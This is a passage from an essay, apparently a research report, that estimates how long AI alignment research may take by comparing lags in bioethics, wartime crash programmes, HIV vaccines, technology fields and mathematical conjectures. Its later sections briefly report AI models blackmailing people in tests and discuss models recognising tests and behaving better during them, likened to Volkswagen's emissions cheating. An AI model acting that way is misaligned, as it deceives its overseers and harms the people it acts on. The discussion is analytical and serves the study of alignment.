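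The comparison with Europe shows that new technology was not enough to create an independent profession of bioethicists. It can't show how much the American Medical Association mattered, because American courts and hospitals also differ from European ones. Muehlhauser finds Baker's account compelling but warns that he read or skimmed only a few histories. The vacancy Baker describes probably explains why outsiders gained the authority, and government demand explains when. The grants mattered because the scholars and their textbook were ready by then.

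### Whether the committees work

By 1993 one state had passed a law requiring hospital ethics committees. Hoffmann found such support surprising because there was little data on what the committees achieved. Many had not settled on a purpose, and one in Minnesota had deliberately never written its purpose down, for fear of upsetting the hospital's physicians.

Research review boards have a clearer purpose, to protect participants, but the evidence on them is not much better. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 empirical studies of ethics review. None involved a controlled trial, and only seven collected data from research participants. About three quarters examined administrative processes.

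Direct observation suggests that boards concentrate on paperwork. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues recorded 104 reviews at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of reviews, but in half they did not compare the risks of the research under review with its benefits. Members may have done so privately before the meeting. Even so, this comparison is one of the boards' main tasks under the Belmont Report.

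Consent forms also fail to inform some participants. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies and found that about 76 percent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time and about 75 percent understood that taking part was voluntary. Roughly a quarter therefore missed each of these points, on which consent depends. Researchers can at least test ways to improve consent in randomised trials. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts tested this way, such as longer discussions and quizzes.

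Government inspections reveal little about whether review boards protect research participants. GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States. From 2010 to 2021 the HHS office inspected an average of seven a year, and in about half of its routine inspections it found that the board had broken the rules. The FDA carried out about 133 inspections a year and found serious violations in 4 percent. In 2009 GAO reported that it had asked three commercial boards to approve a study of a made-up medical device, and one did. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008) write in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* that audits mainly examine a committee's structure and procedures.

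Officials told GAO that their recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems. They and some outside experts pointed out that universities, sponsors and researchers protect subjects too, so it is hard to isolate what a board contributes. Defenders could add that boards deter bad research, because researchers don't propose studies they expect a board to reject. It would be very hard to run another study like Tuskegee openly in the United States today.

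This is a reasonable defence of having rules and reviews, and the lack of proof that they work doesn't show that they fail. But it doesn't excuse how little anyone has tried to find out. The HHS inspector general called for performance measures in 1998. Some experts have suggested giving boards mock proposals with known ethical flaws to see whether they notice, but hardly anyone has done this. According to GAO's later notes on its recommendations, HHS consulted experts about ways to measure effectiveness but did not introduce any.

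### Rules and technical guarantees

Bioethics most resembles the part of AI safety concerned with governance and standards. Governments could require AI developers to submit risky projects to independent boards, and universities could make safety courses compulsory. The American experience suggests that such changes can take less than 15 years once a scandal or a court creates demand. If Baker is right, though, outsiders may find it harder to gain authority over AI than they did over medicine. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own alignment researchers, so they have not neglected the subject as American doctors did.

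The fast growth of bioethics is weak evidence that L, the lag from founding to reliable output, will be short for alignment, because alignment requires technical guarantees. People can follow a rule about consent as soon as they decide to, but a committee cannot make an AI system behave well by adopting a rule. A board that reviews a drug trial can ask for animal tests and statistics because other fields have already developed those methods. A board that reviewed a highly capable AI system would want to know how it will act where nobody can check it, and researchers have no reliable way to answer. The board could still refuse permission, which would delay the system and give researchers more time.

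### The dates

Bioethics has no obvious first key result, so most of the lags below start from its first major institute.

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code (1947) | First useful output: federal rules based on the Belmont Report (1981) | 34 years |
| Hastings Center (1969) | First useful output: the same rules (1981) | 12 years |
| Hastings Center (1969) | Routine adoption: 84 percent of medical schools require an ethics course (1984) | 15 years |
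| Hastings Center (1969) | Routine adoption: 60 percent of hospitals have an ethics committee (1985) | 16 years |
| Hastings Center (1969) | Reliable output: good evidence that review boards protect subjects | Not reached by late 2026, at least 57 years |

Starting from Beecher's article would add three years to the last four rows. The field probably became self-sustaining at about the same time as routine adoption, since medical schools and hospitals then needed bioethicists whether or not a few foundations kept paying. The last row is censored because nobody has measured how well review boards protect people, though they may have done it well for decades. In computer security, the same row is censored because attackers keep proving that common systems are unreliable.

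## War and crisis: what urgency shortened and what it did not

Congress regulated research on people two years after the Tuskegee scandal, so alarm can make institutions act quickly. If it can also make science mature quickly, premise 2 is doubtful. A government frightened by AI might then shorten L by giving the best researchers a deadline and almost unlimited money, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb. In some past emergencies, researchers produced what people needed within a few years, but in others they spent billions of dollars over decades without producing it.

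### The American war effort

In June 1940 the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. A year later his committee became part of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered military medicine. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that OSRD spent over 536 million dollars through more than 2,500 contracts, at least ten times what the whole government had been investing in research.

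OSRD left most of the research to universities and firms. Its scientists and military officers agreed on a problem, chose a contractor who could start soon, and let the contractor decide how to tackle it. A review could take less than a week, and contractors usually began work weeks or months before signing anything. MIT received 23 percent of the money. By October 1941, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists had taken part.

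Bush backed only projects that could help win the war. He preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. James Conant, another of OSRD's leaders, said that the time for basic research is before a crisis. OSRD's leaders favoured work that already looked close to a result, so its successes make urgency look more effective than it would be in an average field. Gross and Sampat also warn that much of the history comes from participants who had their own policies to promote.

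*America, Jump-started* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) found that the effort created clusters of technology firms across the country, with effects that lasted until at least the 1970s, and permanently shifted American invention towards the subjects OSRD had funded.

### What the successes started with

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split, according to the National Park Service, and the first atomic bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945. For the first three years the American effort was small, and OSRD's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military use. The all-out effort began in December 1941, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. By then physicists had good reason to think a bomb would work, and the main obstacle was making enough uranium-235 or plutonium. In May 1942 they had five possible methods and proposed building pilot plants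 for all of them before any had been shown to work. That December, researchers in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction, but their reactor would have taken 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

OSRD's fission contracts totaled 19 million dollars. The Army took over in 1943, and by the end of the war the project had cost 2.2 billion dollars, more than a hundred times as much. It employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work*. Most of the money went to building and running factories.

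Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody had purified its active substance, penicillin, well enough for clinical tests until Howard Florey and Ernst Chain's laboratory at Oxford took up the work in 1939. Florey went to the United States for help in 1941. There, drug firms and a government laboratory worked on growing more mould, while chemists tried to work out penicillin's structure and make it artificially.

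Gross and Sampat report that monthly output of penicillin grown from mould rose from 425 million units in 1943 to 117.5 billion in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion a year later. A patient needed about a million units, so the monthly supply grew from enough for about 425 people to enough for nearly 650,000. The chemists trying to synthesise penicillin had promised results within months, but they had not found a practical method when OSRD closed their programme. A chemist at MIT first synthesised it in 1957. This is probably the best natural experiment in the subject, because both groups worked on the same drug for the same agency in the same war, but one had to scale up a known process and the other had to discover a new one.

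OSRD's malaria programme followed the same pattern. Researchers tested over 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. Atabrine, which was already on sale before the war, protected American troops once researchers had established that it was safe. The programme's best new drug, chloroquine, arrived too late for the war. German chemists had already made it in 1934 but rejected it as too toxic.

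Radar also relied on old science. In 1904 a German inventor patented a way to detect ships by radio echoes, and by 1939 several countries had working radar. In the autumn of 1940 British scientists brought the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that made powerful radio waves of short wavelength and so allowed radar sets small enough for aircraft. MIT's radar laboratory opened that November with about 20 scientists and was testing sets from the roof by January. It eventually employed nearly 4,000 people and supported over 100 different systems. By 1943 most of its work had moved from research to engineering, production and use.

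The Covid-19 vaccines were faster still. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and British and American regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. It contained messenger RNA, which instructs the body's cells to make the virus's spike protein so that the immune system learns to recognise it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown that modifying the nucleosides, the building blocks of RNA, prevents a harmful immune reaction to it. By 2017 other researchers studying a related virus had learned how to hold the spike in the shape that the best antibodies recognise. The American firm Moderna could therefore design its vaccine within days of seeing the sequence. Almost all of the eleven months went on testing and manufacture.

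### How a crash programme saves time

These programmes saved much of their time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another. Suppose research takes three years, trials take two, and building a factory takes two more. Someone who builds the factory during the trials finishes in five years instead of seven, but wastes the factory if the trials fail. In an emergency that risk is often worth taking, but the research still takes three years.

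A guaranteed purchase makes firms willing to take such risks. In July 2020 the American government agreed to pay Pfizer about 2 billion dollars for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. The penicillin firms had a weaker incentive at first. They paid for their own early work on production, and they reportedly hesitated to build mould factories because the factories would be worthless if the chemists succeeded.

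Concentrating talent helps when the parts of a problem depend on each other, as in radar, but it takes people away from other work. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) lists this disruption among the main trade-offs in a crisis. Emergencies also make people accept risks to others. OSRD's medical researchers tested some treatments on prisoners and people in institutions, in ways that would not be allowed today.

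Parallel bets are the most powerful of these methods, but only when the bets can fail for different reasons. If each of five methods has an independent 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

Now suppose that all five methods also need a piece of knowledge that has only a 20 percent chance of turning up in time. The chance of success drops to 0.2 × 0.92, or about 18 percent. Doubling the number of methods to ten raises it only to 20 percent. Past that point, more methods would add almost nothing, and money is far better spent on finding the missing knowledge.

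### Where urgency was not enough

On 23 April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that researchers had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. In her statement, which McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she said she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". People often misreport this as a promise of a vaccine within two years. The science journalist Judith Randal replied in MIT Technology Review that only "the wildest of optimists" expected a vaccine before the end of the decade.

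Heckler's hope came true almost exactly, since the first trial of an HIV vaccine began in Zaire in 1986. But the vaccines didn't work. *What Has 30 Years of HIV Vaccine Research Taught Us?* (Esparza, 2013) explains that most vaccines against viruses imitate the immunity people gain by recovering from an infection. The immune response to HIV doesn't clear the virus or reliably prevent a second infection, so researchers had no such immunity to imitate.

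HIV vaccine researchers first tried to raise antibodies against the virus's outer proteins, but two large trials failed in 2003. They then tried to stimulate the immune cells that kill infected cells, and in 2007 a trial suggested that the vaccine had made some people more likely to catch HIV. In 2009 a Thai trial with 16,402 volunteers found that a vaccine gave 31 percent protection, too little for general use. By 2013 the world had spent almost $9.5 billion on HIV vaccine research since 2000, and the ten-year deadline President Clinton set in 1997 had passed. Esparza, who had worked on the problem for over 25 years, quoted a colleague's view that "we are mostly in the discovery phase".

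He also complained that the whole field, including its funders, had followed one idea at a time, which removed most of the benefit of working in parallel. Later trials failed too. Hindustan Times' *Train the cell, then deploy* reports that in 2026 a new approach produced protective levels of antibodies in a monkey with an ordinary immune system, but in only one animal. Gray (2026) expects the next trial to test whether a vaccine protects people to be at least five years away.

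The American war on cancer had an even broader target. In 1971 President Nixon called for the kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. But cancer is many diseases, and nobody yet knew which genes turn a healthy cell into a cancerous one. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The money was far from wasted, since doctors can now cure most children with leukaemia, but it did not produce the general cure that supporters expected.

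Fusion power would get energy by joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 a fuel pellet at an American laboratory released more energy than the lasers had delivered to it, but the lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the pellet released. By late 2026 no fusion plant was supplying electricity to the public. Fusion is weaker evidence of the limits of urgency than the other two cases, because governments never treated it as an emergency for long. American funding rose after the oil crisis of 1973 and fell once oil was cheap again.

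### HIV drugs

Treatment for HIV progressed much faster than vaccination. Researchers isolated the virus in 1983, and American regulators approved the first drug, AZT, in March 1987. Treatment came that quickly because AZT already existed. A chemist had made it in 1964 as a possible cancer drug, according to *New Therapies and Strategies to Curb HIV Infections*. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?* reports that in the first trial, one of 145 patients on AZT died, compared with 19 of 137 on a placebo.

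The benefit didn't last, because the virus soon became resistant. Simplified arithmetic shows why combining drugs works better. Suppose one new virus in 30,000 happens to resist any given drug, and an untreated patient produces 10 billion new viruses a day.

1. About 330,000 of each day's viruses resist one drug, so resistance to a single drug is there from the start.
2. About 11 a day resist two particular drugs.
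3. A virus that resists three appears only about once in seven years, and a patient who takes all three drugs produces far fewer viruses in the first place.

Doctors needed drugs that attacked HIV in different ways, and chemists had to invent some of them. The new drugs arrived in 1995 and 1996, and according to *Translational HIV-1 research*, Dutch doctors began using combinations on a large scale in June 1996. People who keep taking these combinations now have a close to normal life expectancy.

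Cockburn and Henderson found that important drugs typically took 28 years, counting from the enabling science. On that basis HIV treatment took 26 years rather than 13, because its enabling science includes the discovery in 1970 of reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that AZT blocks. Some of the enabling science came from the war on cancer and earlier cancer research. The American team that helped identify HIV worked at the National Cancer Institute, and Heckler called the virus a variant of a known human cancer virus.

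### Compressing development and compressing discovery

The cases broadly support the hypothesis that a crisis shortens development and production much more than discovery.

| Effort | Earlier science | Urgent effort begins | Result | Lag from earlier science | Lag from urgent effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Fission (1938) | 1941 | First test (1945) | 7 years | 4 years |
| Penicillin | Fleming's mould (1928) | 1941 | Mass supply (1944) | 16 years | 3 years |
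| Microwave radar | Radio detection of ships (1904) | 1940 | Core technology largely working (1943) | 39 years | 3 years |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Modified nucleosides (2005) | January 2020 | Authorisation (December 2020) | 15 years | 11 months |
| HIV drugs | Reverse transcriptase (1970) | 1983 | Effective combinations (1996) | 26 years | 13 years |
| HIV vaccine | No example of lasting immunity | 1984 | Not reached by late 2026 | – | At least 42 years |
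| War on cancer | Little knowledge of causes | 1971 | General cure not reached by late 2026 | – | At least 55 years |

The programmes have different end points, so the table can't be used to rank them by efficiency. Which earlier discovery to measure from is also debatable, and a different choice would change several of the lags by decades.

The atomic bomb fits the hypothesis least well. Chemists at Berkeley identified plutonium only in early 1941. In 1944 physicists learned that their simplest bomb design would not work with it, and they developed a much harder one within about a year. The cavity magnetron was also a wartime invention, and some of the HIV drugs were new molecules aimed at an enzyme unknown before the epidemic. Urgency can evidently speed up discovery when researchers have a good theory of what to look for and can test their guesses quickly. Nuclear physicists had both,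 while vaccine researchers had to wait years for each large trial and often could not explain the result.

Fusion poses the opposite challenge to the hypothesis. Physicists understood the basic reaction before the Second World War, so the rest looked like engineering, yet it has taken over seventy years. One could reply that they still had to discover how extremely hot gas behaves, but if we call a problem "discovery" whenever it turns out to be slow, no case could count against the hypothesis.

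Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* has a similar difficulty. It measures delay only from the point when an invention is technically possible and somebody will pay for it, and it considers the decade between Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the Oxford work on it normal. On this model, emergency money immediately creates a buyer and adds researchers, but it can't by itself supply missing science. The model is sensible, though a reader objected that it could explain almost any delay.

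A fairer test, using only what people knew at the start, is whether they could name a method for each remaining step and whether each method had worked at least on a small scale. The penicillin growers would have passed in 1941, and the Covid vaccine designers would nearly have passed in 2020. The penicillin chemists, Heckler's vaccine researchers and Nixon's cancer researchers would have failed. Confidence was a poor guide to how soon the work would succeed. In 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease official, forecast a Covid vaccine in 12 to 18 months, and *How Long Will It Take Until There’s a Vaccine?* in The Nation compared this with the forecast Heckler made in 1984. The Covid vaccine arrived slightly sooner than Fauci forecast. The two cases differed in the state of the science, which outsiders could have asked about at the time.

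### What an alignment crash programme would need

A crash programme in alignment would most need a quick and trustworthy way to tell whether a method had worked. OSRD's doctors could see whether a patient recovered, and Covid researchers could count infections. Alignment researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in a test, but they can't yet tell whether a system smarter than its overseers would behave well where nobody can check. Without a way to tell, a programme could spend billions on a method that fails in use, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the first such failure could leave no chance to try again.

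It would also need a method that already works on a small scale for the same kind of problem, so that the remaining work is mostly scaling up. Some alignment work may meet this condition. Leike reports that extra training data and prompts stopped models from blackmailing people in tests, and urgent funding could help every developer apply known remedies like this. The theory of generalization that Pachocki considers missing looks more like the HIV vaccine in 1984. Backing many agendas at once would help if they could fail for different reasons. If they all assumed, for instance, that a model's written reasoning accurately shows why it acts, they would probably fail together.

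Finally, it would need enough trained people from the start. OSRD could recruit most of the country's leading physicists because universities had spent decades training them for other reasons. Alignment has far fewer specialists, although researchers from neighbouring fields could learn the subject and AI systems might do some of the work. If Conant was right about when to do basic research, a government that waits for an alarming accident before funding alignment heavily will have to rely mostly on the theory that exists by then.

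## From separate histories to a base rate

The five field histories measure lags between different kinds of event, so we need to choose comparable dates before comparing the lags. The table below gives each case one main start date, usually that of the first key result, and counts the years from then to the first useful output and to reliable output. The last column shows how the lag to reliable output changes if we use other dates from the histories.

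| Case | Start | First useful output | Reliable output | Reliable output, other dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption | Diffie and Hellman's paper (1976) | 13 years | 42 years | 25 to 48 |
| Lattice cryptography | Ajtai's paper (1996) | 26 | 28, provisionally | At least 30 |
| Computer security | Anderson's panel (1972) | 13 | At least 54 | 12 to at least 56 |
| Steam boilers | Franklin Institute report (1836) | 16 | 79 | 79 to about 115 |
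| Airliners | First powered flight (1903) | Not dated | 85 to 94 | 57 to 94 |
| Molecular biology | Double helix (1953) | 29 | 29 | 9 to 49 |
| Bioethics | Hastings Center (1969) | 12 | At least 57 | At least 60 |

Computer security and bioethics are censored cases with lags of more than 50 years, so the median of all seven lags must lie between 54 and 79 years. The median of the other five is 42 years.

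The choice of dates matters as much as the treatment of censored cases. The median is 28 years using the shortest lag in each row and at least 56 years using the longest.

Seven cases are too few to give a precise figure. On the main dates, none of them reached reliable output in less than 28 years. If half of all comparable fields were faster than that, a random sample of seven would include no fast fields less than 1 percent of the time (0.5⁷). But if a fifth were faster, the sample would include none of them 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷), so we can't rule out a sizeable minority of fast fields. The seven are also not a random sample, since they are famous and each illustrates a particular difficulty. Nor are they fully independent, because lattice cryptography inherited much of its method from public-key encryption. They are good evidence against assuming that a new field will be reliable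 within a decade or two, but they don't help much in choosing between 40 years and 80.

### Ten technology fields

Snodin and Kinniment's study has more cases and a single rule for dating them. They looked for technologies with a clear goal and a substantial academic field. They favoured recent fields and large ones, partly because large fields are easier to research. They chose AI, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits, clean meat (grown from animal cells), atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) and a programme for repairing the damage of ageing. According to the project's *Overview*, they also collected data on reusable spacecraft but left them out because most of the development happened outside universities.

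Time to maturity runs from when somebody first deliberately works on the technology until the field becomes self-sustaining. As signs of this, Snodin and Kinniment look for steady money from diverse sources, many groups that keep applying for it, and agreement on the field's main problems. They judge that quantum computing was not yet self-sustaining in 1993, when a few theorists worked on it with general physics funding. In their view it had become so by 1996, because Shor's algorithm had made it strategically important and the American government was asking for research proposals.

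Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, with a median of 18. The other two had not done so after 31 and 40 years. Genetic circuits were the fastest and clean meat the slowest, and a commenter on the report suspected that the two counts started from different kinds of event. Snodin replied that they had started the count for clean meat in the 1950s because they believed Willem van Eelen was already working on it then, but knew of nobody working on genetic circuits until much later.

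The dates are rough. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches, and the *Overview* says that dating the milestones took more subjective judgement than any other step.

### Working out the chances by hand

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates how long something takes when some cases are unfinished. It keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as anybody observed it, then removes it without treating it as a success or a failure. At each age when a field becomes self-sustaining, we multiply the share not yet established by

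1 − (fields established at that age ÷ fields still in the count).

| Age | Fields still in the count | Established at this age | Share not yet established |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 16 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 |
| 17 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
| 19 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |
| 26 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3 |
| 31 | 3 | 0, one leaves the count | 0.3 |
| 40 | 2 | 0, one leaves the count | 0.3 |
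| 63 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 × 0/1 = 0 |

A forecast for an existing field should use only the fields that were still unestablished at the same age. The share of fields still unestablished was 0.9 at age 12, 0.5 at age 20 and 0.3 at age 30. A field not established at 12 therefore has a chance of 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44 percent, of becoming established by 20, and a chance of 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 67 percent, of becoming established by 30.

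These percentages are plain fractions, four fields out of nine and six out of nine, because no field left the count before age 31. Even if the nine were a random sample, the true chance, estimated here at 44 percent, could easily be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent.

Censoring has more effect on the average. The eight established fields took 23.5 years on average, while the Kaplan–Meier average for all ten is 31. About 11 of those 31 years come from the stretch between ages 26 and 63, whose length depends entirely on clean meat. The curve's final value of zero implies that every field succeeds by age 63, but this is also an accident of the sample, and Snodin warns against believing it.

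The method also assumes that unfinished fields dropped from the count were as likely to mature as the fields that remained. That is doubtful here, because the two unfinished fields may have impossible goals.

The same method applied to the seven cases in the combined table gives a 29 percent chance of reliable output within 30 years and a 43 percent chance within 50. The median is 79 years, but it depends on steam boilers alone, since only boilers and airliners are left in the count by then.

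The times for the seven cases are much longer than those for the ten technologies, mainly because a field can sustain itself long before its output is reliable. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* dates fusion power's establishment to 1955, but more than seventy years later no fusion plant was supplying the public with electricity. It dates RNA vaccines to 2005, fifteen years before regulators authorised one. It dates AI to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, although the field's funding later collapsed, and Snodin concedes that one could argue AI stopped being self-sustaining at some point between 1960 and 2000.

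Alignment may already be self-sustaining, since AI companies, charities and governments all pay for it. If so, the 44 and 67 percent figures are for a milestone it has already reached, and they don't indicate when its methods will work reliably. Another commenter on Snodin's report pointed out that a field could meet the definition with money from companies that want to bias its results. That concern applies to alignment, which depends heavily on the firms whose products it studies.

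### How long conjectures stay open

None of the ten technologies was mainly a search for a theory. If alignment needs a theory of generalization, a closer comparison might be mathematical conjectures, which are precise statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists several that mathematicians eventually proved. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Weil conjectures 24, the Burnside conjecture 60 and the Heawood conjecture 78.

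In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 percent chance that somebody would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. Readers of New Scientist, which published the estimate, objected that the sample left out problems that were still open. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) therefore used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled and 84 still open. It found that most of the data fit a simple model about as well as any other. An open conjecture in this model has a 1 percent chance of being settled each year, so the average wait is 100 years.

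Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a similar study by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts also took its conjectures from Wikipedia, so the two studies are not independent. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, it estimated a half-life of 117 years, meaning half of the conjectures are still open 117 years after being posed.

People summarise both results as "about 100 years", but the first is an average wait and the second is a half-life. An average wait of 100 years corresponds to a half-life of 69 years, and a half-life of 117 years corresponds to an average wait of 169 years. The chance that mathematicians settle a new conjecture within 20 years is 18 percent on the first model and 11 percent on the second.

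In both models, a conjecture that has been open for a century is no closer to a solution than a new one. This matters for Hisano and Sornette's own forecast of a 41 percent chance that somebody would settle P versus NP by 2024. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant 1 percent chance a year also gives 41 percent over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. The problem was still open when they wrote in 2012, and at the same rate the chance of settling it in the remaining twelve years was only about 11 percent. No proof had appeared by the end of 2024, which is a little more surprising if the chance was 41 percent than if it was 11 percent.

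Hisano and Sornette doubt that the data can support any firm conclusion. The number of new conjectures has grown by about 2 percent a year, so mathematicians posed only about a seventh as many a century ago as they do now. Few conjectures are old enough to have waited 100 years, so long waits would be scarce in the data even if they were typical. The list also favors famous conjectures, and one that somebody proves in three years rarely gets a Wikipedia entry, which makes the waits look longer than they are. Bergal adds that people may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, which would make the waits look shorter.

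Finding a theory of alignment is harder than proving a conjecture in that nobody has yet stated what a theory of generalization would have to explain. Mathematicians know exactly what they have to prove and can check a proof. But several different theories might work for alignment, which could make finding one easier than proving a specific statement. I would use the conjectures only as evidence against the idea that able people usually settle a hard theoretical question within a decade or two.

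The historical rate may no longer hold in mathematics itself. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that on 1 August OpenAI credited its model Astra, then unreleased, with ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left open. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, said such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

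### The fields nobody remembers

Survivorship bias arises when failed cases are missing because they left little record. Censoring is easier to handle because we know the unfinished cases exist.

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology are two of the few failures that people still discuss. Cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, began in the 1960s, and by the mid-2010s companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is essentially what Snodin and Kinniment call atomically precise manufacturing. Eric Drexler and others have promoted it since the mid-1980s. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme, it mostly left Drexler out and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science.

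Muehlhauser suggests that advocates of both fields made avoidable enemies by seeking publicity before they had done much technical work and by disparaging the neighbouring sciences they needed to recruit from. According to one cryonicist's history, scientists who study living tissue at low temperatures changed their society's rules to keep cryonicists out. Muehlhauser stresses that these are rough impressions and that the fields may have stagnated simply because their central claims are wrong. Snodin and Kinniment's data fit either explanation. Both of the fields in their data that failed to become established faced opposition from mainstream scientists and lacked even an early prototype, a combination found in none of the eight that succeeded. Both had received at least a million dollars a year (in 1990 dollars) for a decade or more from funders willing to risk failure, so lack of money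 was not the obvious obstacle.

We know about these two fields because their advocates were good at getting attention and because donors kept them going. A field that five people tried for eight years and abandoned probably wouldn't appear on anyone's list. If Snodin and Kinniment missed five fields that never became self-sustaining, then six of the fourteen fields not yet established at age 12 would have succeeded by age 30, instead of six of nine. The chance of success would fall from 67 percent to 43 percent.

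The reference class should include projects that turned out to be impossible, because people in a young field usually can't tell whether their goal is achievable. Many researchers believe alignment is possible, but some alchemists were just as confident about their own goals. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* lists 11 ambitious goals in science and engineering that researchers achieved, with a median of 75 years. If every such goal succeeded on that schedule, more than half would be achieved within a century. Davidson conservatively estimates 25 percent, after adjusting for the failures missing from his list. The size of that adjustment is a judgement, since nobody has counted the failures.

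### Calendar years and researcher-years

Measuring effort in researcher-years instead of calendar years can change a forecast substantially. Davidson estimated the chance that by 2036 somebody would build an AI that could do virtually any mental task as well as a person, based only on how much effort had already failed to produce one. His central estimate was 4 percent using calendar years and 8 percent using researcher-years, because he expected the number of AI researchers to grow by 11 percent a year.

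*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a model in which the speed of progress rises with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, because people partly duplicate one another's work. In this model, if 100 researchers would need ten years to solve a problem, 200 would need about six years rather than five.

1. They would use 100 × 10 = 1,000 researcher-years.
2. With 200 researchers, progress is 2^(3/4) = 1.68 times as fast.
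3. The work takes 10 ÷ 1.68 = 5.9 years instead of five, and uses about 1,190 researcher-years.
4. Finishing in five years would take about 252 researchers, since 2.52^(3/4) = 2.

Adding researchers saves less time if some experiments have to follow one another. If four of the ten years are spent waiting for earlier experiments to finish, 200 researchers need 4 + 6 ÷ 1.68 = 7.6 years, and even 1,000 researchers need about 5.1. The power of 3/4 is an assumption about research across the whole economy, so it may be wrong for a single field.

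In the same model, progress also gets harder as technology improves. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of the technology level takes about 5.3 times as long as the one before. If alignment is similar, researchers achieve more per year early on than later, and a field that has done half the work may have far more than half of its results.

A growing field looks younger when its age is measured in researcher-years rather than calendar years. If the number of alignment researchers has been growing by 20 percent a year, all the work so far amounts to about five and a half years at today's staffing. But past fields usually grew too, so a lag in calendar years already includes some growth. Using researcher-years would justify a shorter forecast only if alignment is growing faster than those fields did, and nobody has counted the researchers in the five histories well enough to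 check.

The better unit depends on what limits a field's progress. A larger team could probably have finished the seL4 proof sooner, but hiring more engineers would have done little to persuade boiler owners to accept regulation.

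## Whether alignment belongs with these fields

Premise 3 of the argument is that alignment resembles past fields in whatever made them slow. If it doesn't, their lags are poor evidence of how long alignment will take. There are reasons to expect alignment to take either more or less time than those fields did, and the history of one branch of machine learning is relevant to both.

### Changing systems and hidden behaviour

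Developers replace AI models every few months, so a finding about one model may be out of date before anyone has built on it. Progress can also reverse. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares four generations of Google's Gemma models, released from 2024 to 2026, partly by testing whether attacks developed against one generation still work on later ones. Safety did not improve steadily across the generations, but the models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, so newer training is not the only possible cause of the changes in safety.

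Older fields also studied technology that kept changing. Boiler pressures kept rising, yet the Franklin Institute's findings remained true. Most leading language models since 2018 have been variants of one design, the transformer, so methods developed on one model have some chance of working on the next. Constant change probably wastes some research, but it isn't a strong reason to expect a much longer lag.

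A more serious difference is that an AI may recognise a test and behave better during it. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that current models still sometimes mistake tests for reality, but they expect this to end. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleaner during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and researchers caught the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Alignment researchers can likewise study how models behave in ordinary use, but they can't do the same for a situation in which misbehaviour would be catastrophic.

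### The argument that there is no second attempt

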